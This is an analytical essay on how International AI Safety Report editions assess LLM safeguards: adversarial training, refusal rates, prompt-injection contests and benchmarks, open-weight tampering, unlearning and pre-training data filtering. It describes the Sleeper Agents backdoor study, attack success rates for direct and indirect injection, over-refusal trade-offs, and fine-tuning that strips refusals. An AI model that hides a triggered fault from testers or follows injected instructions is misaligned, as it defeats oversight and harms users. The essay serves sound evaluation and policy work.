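- Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, circuit breakers among them, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the twelve had reported rates close to zero, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

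These tests mostly used small research models, and the largest companies publish little about their own adversarial training, which may be better. But the tests are strong evidence that a low attack success rate in the paper introducing a defence has poorly predicted how well the defence withstands determined attackers. The 2026 report cites Li and colleagues when it concludes that attackers consistently develop new attacks that work.

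Gaps in training coverage can cause failures even without a clever attacker. All three full-length editions mention research in which chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages under-represented in their training data, and the 2026 edition adds that these include many languages of the Global South. In January 2025 Bengio singled out inputs that include images as a weakness of adversarially trained systems. Ten months later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) pointed to AI agents, which work in such varied settings that a safeguard may meet conditions its training never included.

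The 2025 report also suggested getting around the problem by reacting quickly to new attacks. It cites a study in which a system stopped more than 95% of attacks after seeing one example of the same kind. This shortens each round of attack and response from weeks to perhaps hours, but someone first has to notice an example.

### What robustness costs

The interim report's second limit was that adversarial training can reduce ordinary performance. The evidence came from vision models. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by eight points and raised it on attacked ones by 42. It also takes more computation, since every training step includes a search for attacks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a sample worksheet on the standard method that lists both lower accuracy on clean data and considerably higher training costs.

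Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss can be unavoidable. Their argument works for a classifier that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs:

1. One strong clue points to the right animal 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it.
2. Many faint clues each lean slightly towards the right animal. Together they settle the matter almost every time, but the attacker can shift each one just enough to make it lean the other way.
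3. A classifier that uses all the clues can reach 99% on untouched photographs.
4. After an attack on a dog photograph, the strong clue usually still points to a dog while the faint ones point to a cat. An untouched cat photograph with a misleading strong clue looks exactly the same, and such photographs make up 5% of all cat photographs.
5. A classifier with a 1% error rate can afford to call at most one in five of those cat photographs a dog. It therefore recognises at most a fifth of the attacked dogs whose strong clue is right, which comes to 19% of all attacked dogs.

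A classifier that ignores faint details is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Compared with a classifier that uses them, it is four points less accurate on ordinary photographs but at least 76 points more accurate under attack, because the most informative details are also the easiest to fake.

The equivalent in language models is over-refusal. Attackers often wrap a harmful request in fiction or professional jargon, and a model that learns to distrust these will also refuse legitimate requests from novelists and nurses. The 2025 report, unlike the interim report, adds that whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, which developers don't know while they train the model. The 2026 report drops this point from its discussion of adversarial training but makes a similar one about human feedback, noting that a question about weaknesses in biothreat planning could come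 from a defender or an attacker.

Newer methods have reduced the measured loss in performance. Circuit breakers lowered the usefulness score from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00. Part of R2D2's low score may be due to its fine-tuning before adversarial training, which differed from that of the other two models. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, compared training on internal states with training on inputs for image classification, text classification and text generation. Training on internal states usually did better on both unfamiliar attacks and clean data.

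By contrast, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in their 2025 paper *Safety Tax* that safety fine-tuning made reasoning models refuse harmful requests again but also made them reason less well. This finding concerns safety training in general, and the Second Key Update cites it in a passage on limiting dangerous capabilities rather than in one on adversarial training.

### Training that hides the fault

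The interim report's third and most worrying limit was that adversarial training can sometimes make language models less robust to attacks not included in the training. The example with versions A and B shows one way this could happen, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, shows another.

Researchers gave models a hidden fault, a hostile reply that should appear only when a certain marker was in the prompt. Red-teamers who didn't know the marker found other prompts that also set off the reply, and the researchers trained the model not to give it on those prompts. The model stopped giving the hostile reply there but still gave it when the marker was present. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers without the marker would now have found a model that looked safe. Because the researchers planted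 the fault themselves, the experiment cannot show how often such faults arise by accident. It does show that adversarial training can lead a model to pass every test its developers know how to run without removing the underlying problem.

Latent adversarial training offers a partial answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Abhay Sheshadri, Casper and colleagues used it to remove planted faults without knowing the trigger. They had to know what the bad behaviour looked like, but developers can often describe the harm they fear even when they can't guess the prompt. The method also outperformed R2D2 against jailbreaks with far less computing.

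### How the verdicts moved

| Edition | Verdict on the method | Needs examples of failure | Costs ordinary performance | Can weaken resistance to other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | A principal method, "not sufficient by itself" | Yes | Yes, mainly from vision models | Yes, for language models |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | Helps "only to a limited extent" | Yes | Not in its passages on the method | Not in its passages on the method |
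| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Improved, yet "remains imperfect" | Not stated | Only for safety measures in general | Not stated |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Effective, but "robustness challenges persist" | Yes | Only for safeguards in general | Not stated |

The 2024 report stated without qualification that adversarial training improves robustness. Eight months later, the 2025 report added that it does so only to a limited extent. It kept the phrase "not sufficient by itself" and explained that adversarially trained systems are still generally vulnerable. Its section gives two different judgments on the new work with internal states. The summary describes progress in attacks and defences "without a clear winner", while the main text concludes that attackers still have the advantage. The main text is closer to the evidence of the time, since Andriushchenko, Schwinn and Li had all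 published their attacks by then. Bengio added that if understanding of model internals improves, it may eventually favour the defenders of closed models, because attackers cannot see inside those models.

The Second Key Update seems the most optimistic about progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had improved the method in 2025 by scaling it more effectively and by finding algorithms that make models more robust. They cite ten studies for this, but their reference list dates seven of them to 2024. One of the seven, Casper's paper on latent adversarial training, had already been cited in the interim report. Earlier editions could therefore have assessed part of this progress. The chair or a member of the update's writing group also co-wrote five of the ten papers. Such overlap is common when specialists review their own field, and the update's paragraph also cites an attack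 paper by Andriushchenko, one of its writers, as evidence against the method.

One of the ten studies, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, fits the sentence about scaling only loosely. It measured how much attackers and defenders gain from more computing power. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn from but more computing overall. At every model size tested, extra computing helped attackers more than it helped defenders using adversarial training, although the trend suggested that very large models might reverse this. The trend is a reason to keep scaling adversarial training, but it doesn't show that scaling has worked.

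The 2026 summary table calls adversarial training "effective", the firmest claim about its benefits in any edition. As evidence, the table cites *HarmBench*, which appeared in February 2024, three months before the interim report. *HarmBench* supports the claim against many attacks of its time, but the model it used to demonstrate adversarial training was R2D2, which Andriushchenko and colleagues broke completely within two months. The table also says that challenges persist, citing a 2025 competition in which participants attacked leading models. That evidence is newer and closer to the products people use.

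The 2026 table also describes adversarial training more broadly. In 2024 the term meant constructing attacks and training the model to handle them. The 2026 description also includes any training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, including in new situations. The word "effective" therefore also covers ordinary refusal training, and models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably than they resist determined attackers.

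The body of the 2026 report is less favourable to adversarial training than its table, and is the better guide to the evidence. It calls the method imperfect, repeats that developers need specific examples of failures, and describes the same game of cat and mouse as in 2024. It mentions proposals for larger-scale training and new algorithms, though six of the seven papers behind them date from 2024, and concludes that modern systems "remain persistently vulnerable". Elsewhere, the section says that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow.

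The three limits from 2024 have not held up equally well. Every full report has repeated that adversarial training needs examples, and later experiments have mostly confirmed it. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training weakened the claim for a few months, until attackers adapted.

The report originally stated that adversarial training reduces performance. The 2026 edition lists possible trade-offs between stronger safeguards and usefulness as a challenge for policymakers, without tying them to adversarial training. Some evidence would have justified softening the original claim, notably the small performance loss with circuit breakers. The 2026 edition also describes adversarial training as almost ubiquitous in state-of-the-art models, which suggests that developers find the loss acceptable, whereas the interim report had warned that they might avoid the method where it harmed average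 performance. But no edition gives any of this as a reason for dropping the claim. The best evidence on the performance loss also comes from small models and a general chat benchmark, which could easily miss a rise in needless refusals.

No edition reports evidence that adversarial training no longer weakens resistance to other attacks. The interim report cited two papers for this limit. One of them, Casper's, is still cited in the 2026 report, but only for the need for examples and among the promising new algorithms. The study that removed planted faults could have supported a softer version of the claim, but the Second Key Update cites it only as an improvement in robustness. Since the reports give neither a reason for dropping the limit nor a contrary result, policymakers should assume it still applies.

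## Refusal safeguards and how often they fail

A refusal safeguard is a chatbot's trained tendency to decline requests for help with a crime, and much of adversarial training exists to protect it. For its first eighteen months, the International AI Safety Report series described how often these safeguards fail only in words such as "typically" and "often". In November 2025 it added the estimate that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. That figure comes from tests of prompt injection against AI agents, so it applies more narrowly than the report's wording suggests.

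### How developers train a refusal

The developer starts with a written policy on which requests the model should refuse, such as requests for help building weapons. Staff, contractors or other AI models then produce two sets of examples. One set contains requests that break the policy, each with a reply that is usually a brief refusal and perhaps a safer suggestion. The other contains requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, each with a helpful answer.

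A language model produces text piece by piece. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece and draws one, usually with some randomness. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the chosen replies more probable, by reducing this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen reply | request)

The loss is 2.3 for a reply the model would give 10% of the time and 0.01 for one it would give 99% of the time. Preference-based fine-tuning and adversarial training usually follow.

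Refusal training changes how likely a model is to refuse, but it doesn't add a fixed check. A password check on a file runs before every access, however the request is phrased. With a refusal-trained model, the knowledge needed for a harmful answer usually stays in the weights, and whether the model uses it depends on how closely the request resembles the ones it learned to refuse.

Suppose this resemblance determines the log-odds of a refusal, the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and each added point multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 2.7. The last column shows what happens if more training adds three points to the log-odds for every request. The numbers are invented.

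| Request | Log-odds of refusal | Share refused | Share refused after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 7 | 99.9% | 99.995% |
| Harmful, in unfamiliar wording | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| Legitimate, on a sensitive subject | −2 | 12% | 73% |
| Ordinary | −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Even the plainly worded request gets an answer about once in a thousand tries, so a service that received 100,000 of them a day would answer about 90. The unfamiliar wording gets an answer more than a quarter of the time, although the request is just as harmful. More training prevents most of those answers, but the model then refuses nearly three in four legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. Developers can avoid this tradeoff only where the model can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

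Because the model's replies are partly random, a user can send the same request twice and get a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

The 2025 report cites a study which found that models represent refusal internally in a simple way that attackers can exploit. Doing so generally requires access to the model's weights, whereas an attacker who uses a model on its developer's servers controls only the input text.

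### From "typically" to "sometimes"

The interim report of May 2024 stated that adversaries can "typically" find inputs that reduce the effectiveness of safeguards "with low to moderate effort". The January 2025 report kept the phrase about effort but dropped "typically", and it stated that adversaries can circumvent the safeguards, not just reduce their effectiveness. The first change weakens the claim and the second strengthens it, so the new wording alone does not show that the report's assessment changed.

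The rest of the 2025 section is blunter than the interim report. It states that users can "often" bypass safeguards with jailbreaks, and that finding new jailbreaks that work on leading models is "generally easy". Bengio also noted that it was unclear how widely anyone used jailbreaks to do harm outside research.

The Second Key Update said that attackers "routinely" elicit harmful behaviour, which is at least as strong as "typically". But the heading of that passage attributes this to sophisticated attackers, whereas the two earlier editions said that low to moderate effort was enough. About ten weeks later, the executive summary of the 2026 report said that attacks had become more difficult, but that users could still "sometimes" obtain harmful outputs by changing how they asked.

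| Where | How often attackers succeed | Who, and with what effort | Measurement offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "typically" | Adversaries, low to moderate effort | None |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | "often" | Users and adversaries, low to moderate effort | None |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "routinely"; about half the time | Sophisticated attackers with ten attempts | Prompt-injection rates from developers |
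| 2026 report, executive summary | "sometimes" | Users; attacks "more difficult" | None |
| 2026 report, section on safeguards | "consistently"; "at a high rate" | Attackers, effort not stated | The same rates, with slightly later dates |

The two sentences about users are the most directly comparable, and there "often" became "sometimes", which softens the claim in the safeguard's favour. The wording on unsafe outputs softened too. In 2025 no method could "reliably" prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, while in 2026 developers could not "fully" prevent them. A safeguard that works 99% of the time could be reliable without fully preventing such outputs.

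A policymaker who reads only the 2026 summary therefore gets a milder account than one who reads the section on safeguards, where attackers still succeed at a high rate. Both accounts can be accurate if "consistently" describes how often someone finds a working attack on each new model, and "sometimes" describes how often a particular attempt works. The study cited for successful attacks has figures for both.

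### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they were attacking.

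Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in one of 44 scenarios, with rules it had to follow. In one scenario, a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14 was asked to buy a gun. In another, an assistant with access to medical records was not allowed to share them with other patients. A participant won by getting the agent to break its rules. AI systems judged each submission first, and human experts decided appeals.

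Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once every 29 tries. They got every model to commit every kind of violation the organisers targeted.

The Second Key Update and the 2026 report both cite over 60,000 successful attacks but omit the 1.8 million attempts. On its own, the number of successes mainly reflects how many people took part and for how long. Bengio and colleagues also describe the attacks as making models violate their companies' policies on acceptable behaviour. However, the contest tested whether models followed the rules in the organisers' scenarios, which is different from testing a company's general ban on, for example, helping with weapons.

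The paper distinguishes direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, from indirect attacks, in which the participant hid instructions in material the agent processed. The rates below are shares of sessions, and a session could contain several messages.

| Violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting forbidden objectives | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
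| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, which fits the earlier example of the forwarded invoices. The overall rate of 12.7% therefore depends on the mix of the two. Judging from these rates, about a third of sessions were indirect. If half had been, the overall rate for the same agents would have been about 16%.

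The 4.8% rate for prohibited content under direct attack is the entry closest to an ordinary refusal. It is one of the lowest rates in the table, though the attackers were competing for money and could try again as often as they liked.

### Where "half the time" comes from

After the contest, the organisers built a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) from its results. They selected 4,700 attacks that had worked, up to five for each pairing of a model and a target behaviour, and ran them against 19 models. One attack per behaviour made the models break the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks made most models break them on close to 100%.

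The figure of about half within ten attempts is therefore not the paper's own result for most of the models it tested. The Second Key Update takes the figure from a chart, which it credits to the paper as cited in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. That document describes the model's tests and safeguards and has a section on the ART benchmark. The chart shows the share of successful attacks within ten attempts for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The chart in the 2026 report has the same source and almost the same caption, but its dates run from May 2024 to August 2025. If the captions are right, neither chart includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

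The gap between nearly 100% and about half may exist because the models in the chart are more resistant to attack, or because the testers used a different set of attacks or a stricter judge. "About half" may also describe only the newest models in the chart, since Bengio doesn't tie the figure to any particular model.

The caption also describes each point as a model's rate "shortly after release". That cannot be right for the older models if the attacks come from the contest, because a model from spring 2024 was already about ten months old when the contest began. If testers ran the same attacks against every model, the newest models faced attacks written mostly for older models, and the newest models' developers had had time to study those attacks. A falling rate could then partly reflect the age of the attacks. The effect may be modest, since the benchmark's attacks also worked well against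 Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the contest.

Descriptions of the trend vary in strength. The highlights page of the Second Key Update says attack success rates are "declining over time" and presents this as a sign of better training. The body says they are "falling slightly", according to developers. In the key points of the 2026 section, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the rate "has been falling, but remains relatively high". The contest paper supports the most cautious of these descriptions. It compared the models' robustness with their release dates and concluded that progress had been limited. It also found little connection between robustness and a model's size, capability or computing time per answer.

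The summaries also use broader terms than the chart, which measures prompt injection. The highlights of the Second Key Update mention prompt injection when describing the decline, but then say that sophisticated attackers can bypass "safeguards" around half of the time. The 2026 key points describe a falling rate for "attacks designed to bypass safeguards". A reader would reasonably take either sentence to cover someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison, but the chart has no separate rate for such requests. The contest results suggest that this rate would be lower, at least for a similar amount of effort.

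The number hardened the claim about agents under prompt injection, in the sense used here, because it replaced an adverb with a measurement, but the claim about refusals stayed roughly the same.

### Ten attempts and a hundred

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that fails half the time within ten attempts would fail on about 6.7% of single attempts, and someone who made a hundred attempts would get past it at least once 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts when each succeeds with probability *p*.

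Real measurements don't follow this curve. In late November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the results for one, ten and a hundred attempts. The third column below applies the formula to the one-attempt rate. The last column assumes that 37% of the targets never fail and that each attempt on the others succeeds 7.3% of the time.

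| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent and equal | If 37% of targets never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The simple formula is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. It assumes every target is equally hard, whereas in practice a model may resist attacks in one scenario and fail easily in another. After ten attempts, attacks have already succeeded on many of the easy targets, so further attempts are increasingly spent on the hard ones. Whenever difficulty varies between targets, the average success rate over several attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average difficulty.

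The split into 37% and 63% is only one way to describe these results. Two freely chosen numbers will fit three measurements fairly easily, and a gradual spread from easy to hard targets would probably fit too. Over a thousand attempts, the rate would keep climbing if there is a gradual spread, but would stay at 63% if the remaining targets are truly immune.

A benchmark that replays stored attacks can also understate how often safeguards fail, because it misses how attackers learn. In the 2025 contest, participants saw at once whether an attempt had worked and could adjust the next one. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the month, and according to the paper this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had improved by then. Attacks that beat the sturdier models also tended to beat the weaker ones, so one person's success made the next person's more likely.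 The 63% for Opus 4.5 could therefore be too low for a determined expert who adapts attacks to the model, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did with published defences.

If attackers get past a safeguard half the time within ten attempts, their success rate within a hundred could be anywhere from slightly over half to nearly 100%. Only a test with a hundred attempts can narrow that range.

### Measuring effort in hours

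None of the editions gives a figure for "low to moderate effort". The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, came closer in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a range of harmful requests, for questions about biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, on another released six months later. They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

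This is better evidence than the prompt-injection chart for the 2026 summary's claim that attacks have become more difficult, because it concerns jailbreaks and measures difficulty directly. It came too late for that report, which covers evidence published before December 2025. It also compares only two models in one field, biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their protection. The later model's resistance may come as much from filters around it as from its trained refusals.

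The 2024 wording, "low to moderate" effort, would cover both results, since ten minutes of an expert's time is low effort and seven hours is arguably moderate. The phrase was too broad to reflect a fortyfold change. A working day of expert labour is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a well-funded group, especially if a universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices.

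### Prompt-injection rates since the chart

Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 33.6% within ten attempts is well below the Second Key Update's figure of about half, although the two tests may not have used the same attacks. The model was released within days of the Update and before the 2026 report's cut-off for evidence, but the report's chart ends in August 2025. One model's result is also weak evidence about the field. According to The Decoder, competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

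The 2026 system cards show that a single model can have very different rates. VentureBeat reported the following results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on 5 February 2026:

| Setting | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
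| The same, with extra safeguards | – | 57.1% |

The success rate for the graphical interface again rises much more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. At 17.8% each, eight independent attempts would be enough to reach 78.6%. In coding, the attacks never worked. A single overall failure rate would have to average the 0% and the 78.6%, and would depend mainly on how people use the model. The second row applies to an office that lets the model read web pages and click buttons, and the first applies to a company that confines it to a code repository.

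The organisers of the 2025 contest have since run another, on indirect prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks on 41 behaviours in tool use, coding and computer use. For some pairings of model and behaviour, participants found no successful attack, while in 2025 every model had failed on every target. Some models may have improved, but the contest may also have been harder or had fewer attempts per pairing. The organisers gave the participating developers the full data on attacks against their own models. This should help the developers train against those attacks, but it will also make the benchmark a weaker test of their next models.

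In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called a later model, Claude Opus 5, the company's least vulnerable to prompt injection so far and "very hard" to attack successfully (quoted in Willison, 2026). He cited a section of the system card as evidence but gave no rate himself, so his statement can't be compared with the ten-attempt figure.

Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, with what three competitors had disclosed:

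| Developer | What the company tested | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Yes, at 1, 10 and 100 attempts or at 1 and 200 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services, using known attacks | No, a single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | No published injection test | No |
| Meta, Llama models | A public benchmark of 97 tasks | No |

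Anthropic's disclosure also gives critics the most material. VentureBeat reported in a headline that attackers had hijacked the company's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Companies that publish no tests avoid such headlines. The best-known comparisons between companies, however, appear in Anthropic's own documents and favour its models. The 2025 contest gives that ranking some independent support. It had sponsors from several companies and hid the models' identities from participants, and the Claude models were still the most resistant.

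The Second Key Update attributes the ten-attempt rates in its chart to "AI developers" in general. The four companies' 2026 documents would not be enough to update that chart, because only Anthropic's give a success rate for ten attempts.

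## Refusals in open-weight models

The attackers in the previous section could control only what a model reads, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change the model itself, which usually removes its trained refusals. Every edition that judges safeguards recognises this problem, in firmer words each time. The last two editions also favour keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which seems to hold up better because the model has less dangerous knowledge to withhold.

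### Why more training removes a refusal

Refusal training leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model again with different replies. In the invented example used earlier, the log-odds of refusing a plainly worded harmful request were 7, so the model refused 99.9% of the time. If further training lowered the log-odds by ten points, the model would refuse about 5% of the time. The developer cannot stop this, because the training happens on someone else's computer.

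Removing refusals also takes little data. The model learned its facts from trillions of pieces of text in pre-training, and fine-tuning only has to change when the model uses them. Jain and colleagues (2023) described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that stay largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text.

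Training on harmless data can also remove a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues retrained models protected by circuit breakers on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore remove a safeguard accidentally.

### Why developers cannot take a release back

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a faulty version as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual wrongdoers, but copies remain elsewhere. In the January 2025 report, Bengio noted that Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models of its time with 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick. The model had also reportedly leaked before Meta released it, so developers who mean to keep their weights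 private can face the same problems.

The last two editions both put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for dangerous capabilities as well as benchmark scores, a closed model's refusals withhold a new capability for less than a year before an open-weight model acquires it.

The Second Key Update reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

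### How the verdict hardened

Developers who worry that users will remove a model's refusals can try to remove the underlying capability instead. Machine unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose a particular capability, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. The report's editions assess this method separately from open-weight safeguards in general.

| Edition | Unlearning | Safeguards on open-weight models | Filtering pre-training data |
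|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Can help, but often not robust | No separate verdict | No verdict in its passage on hazardous capabilities |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | Often suppresses capabilities without fully removing them | Easier to remove; resistant methods "nascent" | Attackers can get round limited training data |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Reversible with fewer than 100 examples | "Immature" | Can "more robustly prevent misuse" |
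| 2026 report, February 2026 | Can make models much safer, but hard to do robustly | "Fundamental limitations" | Ten times more effective than defences added after training |

The interim report said that, after unlearning, a model should remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when users try to extract the knowledge, ask in another language or fine-tune it slightly. It concluded that unlearning methods often fell short of this standard and could damage knowledge that developers wanted to keep. It also warned that nobody could practically remove a released model from the market, but it did not assess the overall impact of open release.

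The January 2025 report covered open-weight models in section 2.4, in its chapter on risks, and the 2026 report covers them in section 3.4, among the measures for managing risk. In 2025 Bengio explained that suppression is a problem for governments because a model may appear to lack a dangerous capability that someone can later reactivate. A regulator who tests only the released version could approve a model that becomes dangerous after a little retraining. Bengio also called technical restrictions on fine-tuning "infeasible" for open-weight models, listing this among the challenges for policymakers.

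In the November update, Bengio gave the first number, citing six sources for the finding that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, few enough for one person to compile, can reverse unlearning. He added that people who can fine-tune a model can often reverse direct changes to its internal concepts too.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, omits the earlier number. It describes robust unlearning as "challenging" and cites eleven sources, so the evidence has hardly weakened. It also makes a firmer claim about the benefits, stating that unlearning can make models substantially safer. A reader who compares only the entries on unlearning could conclude that the method had improved.

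The wording on open-weight models in general moved the other way. The earlier term, "immature", suggests that better methods may come with time. The 2026 phrase, "fundamental limitations to how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded", suggests that some weakness will remain even if methods improve. The wording changed in about ten weeks, and the report does not explain why. The change is easy to defend, though, because an attacker with the weights can make as many attempts as they like in private, and the developer can neither see the attempts nor respond to them.

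Among the series' conclusions about safeguards, the one on the limits of refusals in open-weight models has most clearly become firmer against the safeguard. One edition added a measurement, and the next used stronger wording. The record is more mixed for preference-based fine-tuning and adversarial training. However, much of the change on open weights had happened by January 2025, when the report was already using the strong word "infeasible". As of August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove, and listed reliable unlearning among the things researchers need to develop.

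### Leaving the knowledge out

Before pre-training, the developer filters out documents on a dangerous subject, so the model learns little about it and an attacker has less knowledge to recover. The 2025 report listed limited training data among the built-in safeguards that people with the weights can circumvent. Ten months later, the Second Key Update presented filtering as the more robust option.

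*Deep Ignorance* appeared between those two editions. Other open studies of the time had used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained several with 6.9 billion from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They compared a model trained on unfiltered text with others trained on filtered text. The filter had up to three parts:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons.
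2. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pre-training documents.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, could read the rest and decide which to remove.

For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total. They accepted losing some harmless biology to let less of the dangerous material through. In a shorter final stage, they compared using the blocklist alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, with adding the classifier, which cut this to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

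To avoid testing actual weapons knowledge, the researchers used an existing set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects, such as dual-use virology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this set, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and the researchers found no loss of general knowledge.

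They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology documents the filter had targeted. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Retraining them on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

In absolute terms this is a modest amount of tampering. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used 305 million tokens, roughly one part in 1,800 of the pre-training text. The researchers say that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, and point out that the public question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. But they did not test how the quality of an attacker's data affects the result, so how hard the filter is to defeat remains a guess.

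### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model has not learned to refuse, so it will use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them resist using the supplied text, but combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tested. They note that a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it, which limits how much extra help the model gives.

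Filtering also does little about behaviour that needs no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that found models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen it. They hypothesise that a scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas models can pick up insults and a willingness to comply from almost any text. This fits both later editions. The Second Key Update described filtering as probably better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. The 2026 report contrasts broad domains of knowledge with narrower behaviours.

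A third weakness is that filters are imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text. The paper studies filtering individual tokens instead. It is also hard to be sure that a filter has caught everything, because early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data.

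### Whether the evidence for filtering is enough

The 2026 report cites four sources for the general claim that filtering reduces some undesired capabilities. Both later editions rely on a single citation for the claim that filtering resists tampering better than other defences, and the tenfold figure in the 2026 report matches the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. By contrast, the November update cited six sources for the weakness of unlearning.

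Casper, one of the Report's writers, also co-led the study, and seven of its ten authors list the UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the Report's secretariat, as an affiliation. The team released its code and models, so others can check the work, but an assessment's writers should disclose when a favourable finding comes from one of them.

The 2026 sentence also overstates the result. It says that filtering can "prevent adversarial fine-tuning 10 times more effectively" than defences added after training, but no filter prevents someone from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded. The researchers measured how much fine-tuning a model withstood. They tested small models on one subject, using attacks they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better. The November wording, that filtering can prevent misuse "more robustly", was a fairer summary.

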